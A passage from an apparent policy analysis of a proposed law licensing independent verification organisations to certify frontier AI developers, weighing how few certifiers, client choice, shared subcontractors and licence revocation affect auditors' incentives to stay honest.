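Most of these rules work best when there are several competent certifiers to choose from. If six developers shared two IVOs, random assignment would only choose between those two, and rotation would mean swapping clients. Each IVO would know that the other would take over its work. That might make both more careful, or it might lead them to avoid embarrassing each other, since each would eventually inherit the other's mistakes.

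Licensing six IVOs would make the next one harder to predict, but each would have only one of these clients on average. With r at 0.5, an IVO with one client would stay honest only if the chance of punishment were above 50%, compared with about 17% for an IVO with three. An IVO would have more to lose if it also did other work, such as compliance audits for smaller developers or the audits that the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* will require of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Assignment avoids much of this problem, because a certifier that can't lose a client by failing its model has less to gain from passing it.

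Qualified firms may also be hard to find. According to a 2025 California Legislature analysis, business groups called AB 1405 premature because there were too few standards and qualified auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must retain an IVO within a year after the first one with room for a client is licensed. If that were still the only licensed IVO a year later, they would all have to hire it, and the Under Secretary would find it very hard to revoke its licence.

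The bill would let IVOs hire specialist subcontractors under the same conflict rules. A small group of biologists could then contribute to several assessments without running an IVO. But if two IVOs used the same group, neither could independently check the other's biology results.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what threatens their independence. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before any developer had to retain an IVO. The Under Secretary would also need somewhere to send an IVO's clients if the IVO lost its licence. A government team that could take over those clients for a few months would make the threat of revocation more credible.
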